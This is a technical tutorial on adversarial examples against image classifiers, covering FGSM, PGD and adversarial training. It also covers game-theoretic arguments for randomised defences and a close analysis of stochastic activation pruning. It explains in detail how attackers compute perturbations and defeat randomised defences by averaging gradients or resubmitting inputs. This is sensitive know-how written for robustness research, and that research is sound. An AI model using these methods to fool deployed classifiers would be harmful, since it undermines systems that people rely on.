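# Randomised defences against adversarial examples: random initialisation and stochastic activation pruning

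## What are adversarial examples, and how are they made?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint to see. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and other colleagues had already found that such images exist, and that several networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same one.

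Randomised defences try to protect a classifier by making it unpredictable. The defender may train many networks from different random starting weights and use all of them, or switch off random parts of one network each time it runs, a method called stochastic activation pruning. To judge whether either method helps, we first need to know how an attacker fools a classifier that stays the same.

### The attacker's problem

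An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$, here scaled from 0 to 1, and returns a probability for each possible label. The network's weights $\theta$ determine these probabilities. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives it 1%.

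Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass.

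Most of the experiments on randomised defences use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The condition under the "max" limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8.

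### One step: FGSM

For a small $\delta$ the loss is close to its first-order approximation,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the gradient. Only the sum depends on $\delta$. Every pixel value contributes its own term, and the budget caps each one separately, so the best move is to push every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

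$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

A linear classifier shows why such a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose one separates cats from dogs by taking a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values and adding a constant, with a positive score meaning "cat". Let every weight be either +0.05 or −0.05, and let a certain cat picture score +2, which the standard logistic function converts to an 88% probability of "cat". The attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each of the others by the same amount. Assume that all the values stay within the allowed range. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.0314, or 0.00157, but all 3,072 together lower it by 4.8, to −2.8, and the probability of "cat" falls to 6%.

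Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If each pixel value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.09. The effect of the deliberate attack also depends on the number of inputs, and on a ten-pixel image it would shift the score by only 0.016. Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, so it grows with $n$ even when the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. They tested the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25, which is numerically large but leaves the digits easy for a person to read, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

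For a linear model of that kind, FGSM finds the worst possible change. For a deep network it finds only an approximation, but that is often good enough. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks are too close to linear. That explanation has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to how the function behaves a full $\epsilon$ away, which is a good reason to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

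### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does exactly that. (The attacker climbs the loss, in spite of the name.) The update, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

with a step size $\alpha$ well below $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the attacker within the rules. If a pixel value has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from where it began, $\Pi$ sets it back to the limit, and implementations also clip it to the range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, seven of them for training and twenty for their hardest test.

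The attack begins at a random point, called the random start, inside the allowed box around the image. The loss has many separate peaks in that box, so climbs from different points may end on different peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient of the function the defender will actually run, which a randomised defence is designed to prevent.

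### Training against the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Adversarial training, the most widely studied way of raising the second number, shows a network adversarial examples as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

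$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attacker produces, with the loss averaged over the data. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the current weights, updates the weights using the altered images, and repeats with the next batch.

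The quality of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, and cut their digit network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way learns to handle FGSM's narrow set of examples and has no robustness to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, was 87.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

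Those last three figures describe one network and differ only in the attacker's effort. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein showed this on a large scale in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that AutoAttack brought accuracy below the published figure for all but one of 49 published defences without randomness, and by more than 30 percentage points for eight of them.

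### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the network's gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model and a black-box attacker as one who can only observe its outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, and what they know varies. *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses* (Sharma, 2021) tests one who has the training data but does not know the network's design, and another who knows the design but lacks the weights. The second is stronger and matters most for a defence built on random starting weights.

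An attacker who lacks the target network's weights can train a substitute, attack that, and submit the resulting examples to the target. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool a network they were not made for. Mądry and colleagues measured transfer with a second copy of their CIFAR-10 network, trained in the same way from its own random weights. Seven-step PGD examples made on the copy left the target with 64.2% accuracy, against 50.0% for examples made on the target. When the copy had only ordinary training, its examples did almost no harm, and the target's accuracy was 86.0%. Transfer was therefore only partial in this experiment, and a defender who keeps several networks relies on some examples failing to transfer between them.

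### How good is good?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted networks and lowers a network's score when someone finds a better attack. The table gives some reference points for judging a robust accuracy such as 55% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All are for classifiers that use no randomness when they run.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
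| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Small network (PreActResNet-18), 100 million extra synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% | RobustBench |
| Top leaderboard entry, 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |

The highest figure for a single fixed network is slightly above the leaderboard's. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, by adversarially training a large vision transformer on real and generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists a network called MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench now puts it at 73.10%, after an attack better suited to its unusual design.

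Network size also matters for the comparison, because many of the networks in work on random defences are small, and small networks do worse. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains a ResNet-18, a common small network, to imitate a larger robust network, and reaches 52.46%. A score of 55% under a serious attack is therefore respectable for a random defence made of ResNet-18s, but a score of 80% needs an explanation.

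We also shouldn't expect accuracy under attack to reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the work behind the top leaderboard entry, showed people the 2,629 test images that its best network got wrong under AutoAttack, and the people got many of them wrong too. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy is about 90%. Some of the changes allowed by the 8/255 limit evidently alter what a picture looks like to people.

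Record results for randomised defences belong on a separate list. *DIGN* (2026) adds noise to networks that already have adversarial training and reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 29 percentage points above a network of the same width trained with TRADES, a standard variant of adversarial training. The noise may have removed most of the adversarial examples, or it may have left them in place but made them hard for AutoAttack to find.

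### Three uses of chance

Chance has come up in three places by now, and they are easy to confuse.

The trainer draws a network's random initial weights once, before training. The trained network then gives the same output for the same image every time. Sharma trains 100 networks from different initial weights and combines their predictions by vote. Once built, that system is also a fixed classifier, and a white-box attacker can compute its gradient like any other.

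PGD's random start is part of the attack. It gives the search a fresh chance of finding an input with high loss, and it does not change how the defender's classifier behaves.

A defence can also make random choices while it runs. Stochastic activation pruning does this inside one network, and a defender with several networks can do it by picking one at random to answer each query. The same image may then get different labels if it is submitted twice. Even an attacker who has every weight and knows the probability of every choice cannot know which choice the defence will make next.

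## Why would a defender choose at random?

A defender may benefit from making choices the attacker cannot know, and game theory offers a way to work out how much. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Attack and defence form such a game if each image the classifier gets wrong scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and each image it gets right scores 0 for both. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker picks a perturbation within the budget.

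### Two networks and three perturbations

Take one picture of a cat and two networks, A and B, that both label it correctly. Perturbation *a* fools A but not B, and perturbation *b* fools B but not A. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker uses *a* | Attacker uses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 1 | 0 |
| Defender uses B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker knows how the defender chooses. The attacker then wins every time by submitting *a* if the defender always uses A, or *b* if the defender always uses B.

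Now suppose the defender uses A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, choosing afresh for every image. Perturbation *a* succeeds with probability $q$ and *b* with probability $1-q$. The attacker submits whichever is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two chances equal, with $q = 1/2$. The attacker then succeeds half the time with either perturbation. An uneven mix is worse for the defender. If they use A 90% of the time, *a* succeeds 90% of the time.

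A mixed strategy picks among several actions with set probabilities, while a pure strategy always picks the same action. Rakhlin's *Online Methods in Machine Learning* introduces the subject with what is in effect the same game, in which two players each choose a side of a penny and one of them wins if the sides match. Adding more networks helps further, as long as they fail on different perturbations. With ten networks and perturbations that each fool only one of them, choosing a network with equal probability limits the attacker to a one in ten chance of success.

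If there is also a perturbation *c* that fools both A and B, the attacker can submit it and win every time, whatever probabilities the defender uses. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) make the same point about spam and malware that all of the defender's classifiers get wrong.

A real test set contains images of both kinds. Suppose an attacker can fool A and B separately on every image, and a single perturbation can fool both on 60% of the images. An even mix gets those 60% wrong every time and the other 40% wrong half the time. The attacker therefore succeeds on 80% of the images, leaving a robust accuracy of 20%. This is better than the 0% that either network would score alone, but well below the 50% in the two-by-two table. A larger budget can only make *c* more common, because it allows every perturbation that the smaller one does,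 and more.

### The minimax theorem

In the game without *c*, the order of moves made no difference to how often the attacker won. The defender in effect went first by announcing the probabilities, and the attacker replied. If the attacker had to go first and announce a mix of *a* and *b*, the best mix would again be even, and the attacker would still win half the time.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is so in every finite zero-sum game. Let $L_{ij}$ be the defender's loss when classifier $i$ meets perturbation $j$, and let $q_i$ and $s_j$ be the probabilities with which the defender and the attacker choose them. Then

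$$\min_q \max_s \sum_{i,j} q_i\, s_j\, L_{ij} \;=\; \max_s \min_q \sum_{i,j} q_i\, s_j\, L_{ij}.$$

The defender commits first on the left side of the equation, and the attacker commits first on the right. Both sides equal the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves this value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

*Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) gives an example in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff is 3 or −1 in the top row, depending on the column, and −2 or 1 in the bottom row. With pure strategies, the row player can guarantee only −1 when moving first, but 1 when moving second. With mixed strategies, the row player picks the top row with probability 3/7 and gets 1/7 on average in either order.

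*Minimax via No Regret I* (Li and Man, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose that going first did put the defender at a disadvantage, so that the left side exceeded the right by some gap. Let the two play many rounds, with the defender adjusting the probabilities after each round by a learning rule. The rule guarantees that the defender's average loss exceeds that of the best single choice in hindsight by at most a small amount, which shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. The attacker sees each round's probabilities and replies as well as possible, so the average loss is at least the left side. But the defender does almost as well as someone who knew the attacker's overall mix from the start, so the average loss exceeds the right side by at most that same small amount. The gap is therefore no larger than an amount that shrinks to zero, so it must be zero.

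The theorem assumes that the players have exactly opposite interests, that they care about the average result, and that neither sees the other's draw before acting. It also assumes a finite number of options. Rakhlin shows why this last condition matters with a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever announces a mixed strategy first will nearly always lose, because the opponent can name a number larger than 99% of the draws.

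There are finitely many ways to perturb a stored image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 values. But the number of possible perturbations then has about 3,780 digits, so nobody can find the best mix by writing out the table. Theorists usually let pixel values vary continuously instead, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) examines whether an equilibrium still exists in that setting.

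### Who moves last?

The same table of losses gives different results depending on what each player knows. If the attacker sees which network the coin picked, the attacker always wins. If the attacker knows only the probabilities, the attacker wins half the time. If the defender could tell which perturbation an image carried and choose the network accordingly, the defender would never lose.

Researchers normally assume the middle case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume a white-box attacker who knows everything about the defence except the outcomes of its random choices at run time, for which the attacker knows only the distribution. Such an attacker does not need to randomise. As Rakhlin points out, the expected loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities, so some single perturbation is always among the best replies.

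Stochastic activation pruning gains no advantage merely from pruning after the input arrives, although Sharma argues that this timing gives the defender the "last move advantage". A player who moves last benefits by reacting to the opponent's move, and a defender who tosses a coin after the image arrives isn't reacting to it. The attacker still wins half the time, just as if the defender had tossed the coin a week earlier and kept the result secret. The timing isn't special to pruning either, since every classifier, random or not, receives its input before it answers.

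Stochastic activation pruning does react to the input in one way, since a perturbation changes the values inside the network that set the chances of pruning. But the rule that turns an input into pruning probabilities is the same for every input, and a white-box attacker knows it. The attacker can run a copy of the defence many times on each candidate image, estimate how often it answers wrongly, and keep the image that causes the most errors. The defender moves first by choosing the rule, and the attacker responds to it. Sharma's phrase elsewhere in the same paper, "last mover advantage", describes the attacker's position better.

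Drawing late does have one real merit, which is that nobody can steal or work out a draw that has not happened yet.

### A secret seed and a fresh draw

A defender could also toss the coin once, before deploying the system, and keep the result secret. This is easy on a computer because a program's "random" numbers are all determined by a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same choices. Against a single attack by someone who knows only the odds, a secret seed works exactly as well as a fresh draw for every image. In the cat example, both limit the attacker to an even chance.

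Drawing a new network for each attempt helps the defender from the second attempt onward. If the defender keeps one network and *a* fails, the attacker knows that the network is B, and *b* will work every time from then on. With fresh draws, a failed attempt doesn't help the attacker predict the next draw.

Fresh draws have their own weakness, because the attacker can submit the same image again. Five tries with *a* give a 97% chance of at least one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give the general case in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$, that falls to 12% after twenty tries. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image gains the attacker nothing.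 How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who loses little with each attempt and needs to succeed only once.

A secret seed is stored information, like a network's weights. Under the white-box assumption, the attacker knows the seed, so the defence is an ordinary fixed classifier. The seed protects only against a grey-box or black-box attacker, and only while it stays secret. A network's random starting weights are the same kind of secret.

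Such secrets can be hard to keep. Vorobeychik and Li prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn a close imitation from its answers. Anagram's designers suggested that their intrusion detector, which looks for abnormal network traffic, use a secret random mask to process each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* reports that an attacker who could send the system inputs for a short time could recover the mask. Knowing the mask made evasion easier than it would have been without randomisation. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) describes the same kind of attack on another detector that relied on a secret key.

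### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

Researchers on spam and network security used these ideas well before anyone applied them to deep image classifiers. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest between a filter and people trying to evade it as a game in which each side knew the other's strategy but adapted only once. Later researchers turned to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. This suits spam filtering, because spammers can probe a filter at leisure. The leader may commit to a single filter or to a set of probabilities for choosing among filters. The similarly titled *Adversarial classification* (2018) objects that models in this tradition generally assume that the players know each other's payoffs, which real players do not.

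*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) applied Nash and Stackelberg analysis to an intrusion detector that raises an alarm when a suspicion score passes a threshold. Choosing the threshold at random forced a rational attacker into less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected cost.

Vorobeychik and Li reached a less encouraging result in the same year. They studied a defender with two classifiers that disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs. They assume that an attack aimed at one classifier always fools it and fools the other with probability $1-\Delta$. The defender should then choose each classifier half the time, however accurate each one is, and the attack succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. The cat example without *c* corresponds to $\Delta = 1$, and *c* to $\Delta = 0$.

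Good classifiers seldom disagree, which limits the benefit of choosing between them at random. Two classifiers that each make errors on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so in this model a targeted attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw a related effect in an experiment with spam filters. Switching at random between two filters made them harder to imitate, but the benefit shrank as the defender trained them on more data, because the filters became more similar. Against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad class of inputs, they found that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier instead of randomising.

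The 95% figure does not carry over directly to image networks. It is based on the assumption that an attack on one classifier will fail on the other as often as the two disagree on ordinary inputs, but an attacker does not choose ordinary inputs. Two networks may agree on nearly every clean photograph and still differ on a perturbation made for one of them. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

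Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both sides choose at random. The learner picks a distribution over classifiers, and the attacker picks a distribution over altered data. Each has its own costs, so the game need not be zero-sum and von Neumann's theorem does not guarantee a solution. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each player's expected cost is continuous and is also quasi-convex in that player's own choice, which roughly means that it has no separate valleys. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, their method gave a better trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms than existing secure classifiers did, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in its design. The tests used support vector machines, which are much simpler than deep networks.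 Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss of deep networks, which is a reason to doubt that such networks would meet the quasi-convexity condition.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) write in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that earlier papers proposed random classifiers without a formal reason for them. They give one for a game in which an attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected. The defender must randomise in this game, but only over a small set of simple rules, each of which flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than some threshold. The attacker's incentives determine this set, which excludes most possible classifiers.

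Random training alone does not guarantee useful variety either. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) describes an experiment with 100 decision trees trained on spam data using the random forest method. This method gives each tree a random sample of the examples and, at each split, a random choice of features. Nine of the 57 features still appeared in at least 80% of the trees. A spammer who changes those few features may fool many trees at once, much as *c* fools both networks. Yang and Chen therefore changed the training to spread the trees' reliance over more features, and picked a random subset of trees each time the filter ran.

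### The game behind stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, brought the argument to deep networks. They describe the contest as

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\,\delta}\left[L(\theta_p,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The defender's mixed strategy is $\pi$, and $p$ is one draw from it. The draw changes the network's weights $\theta$ into $\theta_p$, here by switching off some of the network's internal values. The attacker's mixed strategy is $\rho$, from which a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget is drawn. The network's loss $L$ is averaged over both draws. The defender commits first, as on the left side of von Neumann's equation.

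Dhillon and colleagues observe that the optimal strategies in such a game are "in general" mixed, and they offer stochastic activation pruning as a mixed strategy. Both statements are correct, but together they do not justify this particular strategy. The minimum in the equation is taken over every possible $\pi$, and stochastic activation pruning is one of them. Dhillon and colleagues do not derive it from the equation or prove that it does better than the unmodified network.

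A poorly chosen mix can easily be useless or harmful. If *a* fools A and every randomly altered version of A, drawing among those versions gains nothing. If A resists every perturbation of some image and B does not, mixing in B gives the attacker a chance of success on that image that A alone would not. *Randomization matters* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions about the attacker, for any fixed classifier some random one does better, but the defender still has to find the right mix.

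Rakhlin proves that a pure (non-random) strategy is optimal when the defender can choose any point in a convex set (one that contains every average of its members) and the loss is convex in that choice. Suppose the defender names a number between 0 and 1, the attacker names either 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared distance between them. Naming 1/2 every time gives a loss of 1/4, while tossing a coin to choose 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 1/2.

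Cross-entropy is convex in the probability that a classifier gives to the true label, so averaging two networks' probabilities never gives a higher loss than the expected loss of picking one network at random. Suppose the attacker submits *a*, an image whose true label is "cat". Network A gives "cat" 1% and "ship" 99%, while B gives "cat" 90% and "ship" 10%. Choosing between them by coin toss has an expected loss of about 2.36. Averaging their probabilities gives "cat" 45.5%, for a loss of 0.79. But the average puts "ship" ahead, at 54.5%, so the averaging defender gets this image wrong every time, while the defender who tosses a coin gets it right half the time.

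Whether choosing at random helps the defender therefore depends on the metric. It can help when the metric counts mistakes, as robust accuracy does. It doesn't help with expected cross-entropy if the defender can average the predicted probabilities, because the average is a fixed classifier whose expected loss is no higher. Dhillon and colleagues define their game in terms of the loss but report their image results mainly as accuracy. They also average the output of their random networks over several runs before choosing a label, which brings the defence closer to a fixed classifier.

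Experiments by Dhillon and colleagues show that the game does little to explain which random defences work. On the same CIFAR-10 network, they also tried adding random noise to the weights or to the internal values, multiplying either by random factors, and pruning the weights at random. Each of these is also a mixed strategy, so the equation applies equally. Yet none gave any clear robustness, and most of the noisy networks did worse under attack than the original. Dropout, an older method that switches off internal values with equal probability regardless of their size, also gave little advantage. Dhillon and colleagues called it "an open question" why stochastic activation pruning should work when the others did not.

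## How does stochastic activation pruning work?

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sets some of a network layer's activations to zero at random and scales up the rest before the next layer receives them. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs. To compute them, the layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Dhillon and colleagues apply SAP after every ReLU layer.

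### One layer, step by step

Call the activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$, where $a$ is the width of the layer. SAP first turns their absolute values into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{i=1}^{a} |h_i|}.$$

It then makes $r$ draws from the layer, and each draw picks activation $j$ with probability $p_j$. The draws are with replacement, so the same activation can come up several times. SAP keeps every activation that came up at least once and sets the others to zero. Activation $j$ misses a single draw with probability $1-p_j$ and misses all of them with probability $(1-p_j)^r$, so SAP keeps it with probability

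$$k_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

Finally, SAP divides each activation it keeps by $k_j$, the probability of keeping it. For example, if an activation had a 50% chance of being kept and SAP keeps it, its value doubles.

If a layer's four activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they add up to 10, so their probabilities on each draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the results for four draws and for eight.

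| Activation | Keep probability, $r=4$ | Value if kept, $r=4$ | Keep probability, $r=8$ | Value if kept, $r=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870 | 4.60 | 0.983 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 3.95 | 0.942 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 3.39 | 0.832 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.344 | 2.91 | 0.570 | 1.76 |

Suppose $r=4$ and the draws are the first activation, the third, the first again and the second. The next layer receives 4.60, 3.95, 3.39 and 0. If the same image goes through again and the draws include only the first two activations, the next layer receives 4.60, 3.95, 0 and 0.

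Doubling the number of draws makes the layer less random. On average, 3.3 of the four activations survive instead of 2.6, and the survivors stay closer to their original values. The standard deviation of the largest activation falls from 1.54 to 0.52, and that of the smallest falls from 1.38 to 0.87.

When $p_j$ is tiny, $k_j$ is close to $r p_j$, so the scaled activation $h_j / k_j$ has a magnitude of roughly the layer's total absolute activation divided by $r$, whatever the size of $h_j$. If $r$ equals the width of the layer, this is the average absolute activation, so a very small activation is either set to zero or scaled up to about that average.

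### What the scaling preserves

Dividing by $k_j$ keeps each activation right on average. Write $\tilde h_j$ for the value after pruning. It equals $h_j/k_j$ with probability $k_j$ and zero otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde h_j] = k_j \cdot \frac{h_j}{k_j} + (1-k_j)\cdot 0 = h_j.$$

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they give more weight to people whom their sample was less likely to include. The proof does not require the activations to survive independently of one another. (They don't, because a draw that picks one activation cannot pick another.)

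The next layer first takes weighted sums of these values, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If a network only took weighted sums, SAP would therefore leave its average output unchanged, as Dhillon and colleagues note. But real networks apply a non-linear function after each sum, so SAP can change their average output.

Suppose one unit in the next layer takes the first activation, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU. In the original network the activation is 4, so the unit outputs 0. Under SAP with $r=4$, the activation is 4.60 with probability 0.870, and the unit then outputs 0.60. Otherwise the activation is 0, the subtraction gives −4, and ReLU outputs 0. The average output is therefore 0.52. Without ReLU, the values 0.60 and −4 would average to 0, matching the original network.

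Because ReLU cuts off low values and keeps high ones, random changes to its input that average to zero can raise its average output but never lower it. The next layer computes its own pruning probabilities from these shifted activations. The proof therefore covers one layer at a time, given the input that layer receives, and guarantees nothing about the network's final output. Experiments are needed to determine whether a pruned network still classifies well.

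### SAP and dropout

SAP resembles dropout, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) used in *Dropout* to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. During training, dropout keeps each unit with a fixed probability, often 0.5, whatever the size of its activation. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, and training with dropout amounts to training a sample of these with shared weights. After training, users normally switch dropout off and run the whole network, with its weights scaled down to compensate for all the units being active.

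SAP prunes activations only when a trained network runs, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Dhillon and colleagues say that SAP can be added to a trained network without a significant loss of accuracy, while dropout cannot, because SAP is more likely to keep large activations.

In the four-activation example with $r=4$, SAP keeps 64% of the activations on average. Dropout that kept the same share would delete the largest activation 36% of the time, whereas SAP deletes it 13% of the time. The variances of the four activations add up to 16.8 under dropout and 9.9 under SAP.

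No unbiased scheme that keeps as many activations could have much lower variance than SAP in this example. In *Gradient Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization*, Wangni, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied how to drop numbers from a list at random while preserving each number's expected value. They proved that the best way is to keep each number with a probability proportional to its absolute value, capped at 1. Their aim was to send less data between computers that train a model together, but the mathematics is the same. In the example, this rule would reduce the total variance to 9.0. SAP's keep probabilities are similar, since they grow nearly in proportion to the activation's size when it is small and level off towards 1 when it is large.

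Whether the network was trained with dropout also matters. Srivastava and colleagues argue that units in an ordinary network come to depend on particular other units to correct their mistakes, and that dropout prevents this because any of those other units may be absent during training. A network trained without dropout has not adapted to missing units, so it is likely to cope better when the missing activations are mostly small.

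This explains why SAP does limited damage to a trained network, but not why it should stop an attacker. If anything, it is a reason to doubt that SAP would, because a rule that disturbs the network as little as possible also gives the attacker less uncertainty.

Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout gave little protection, whether they added it to an already trained network, trained new networks with it and left it on for testing, or trained with it and then turned it off. They suspect that dropout training pushes all the thinned networks towards the same function, so they would fail on the same adversarial examples.

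In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained with dropout, kept it on at test time, and chose the test-time rate separately to balance accuracy against protection. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that produces a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43% of the time against their defence and 78% against SAP on the same network. They attribute the difference to dropout's gradients varying more from one random draw to the next.

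The two teams' attackers handled that variation differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Dhillon and colleagues let the attacker average gradients over many draws, which removes most of the variation. Wang and colleagues' attacker knew the dropout rates and followed gradients from randomly thinned networks. Large variation makes such gradients hard to follow, but it doesn't mean that fewer adversarial examples exist.

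### How many draws?

The number of draws $r$ sets how random the defence is. With very many draws, SAP keeps almost every activation, the scaling factors approach 1, and the network behaves like the original. With few draws, the network varies a lot from run to run but makes more mistakes on clean images.

Dhillon and colleagues set $r$ as a percentage of each layer's width, which can exceed 100% because the draws are with replacement. They got the best results at around 100%, a setting they call SAP-100. SAP-100 can still prune activations. If all $a$ activations in a layer are equal, each one survives with probability $1-(1-1/a)^a$, which for a wide layer is about $1-1/e$, or 63%.

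Activations in a real layer are far from equal. At the same setting, an activation twice the average survives about 86% of the time, and one a tenth of the average survives less than 10% of the time. ReLU also sets many activations to zero, and SAP never draws those. If half the activations in a layer are zero and the rest are equal to each other, 86% of the non-zero activations survive. The amount of pruning therefore depends on the image as well as on $r$.

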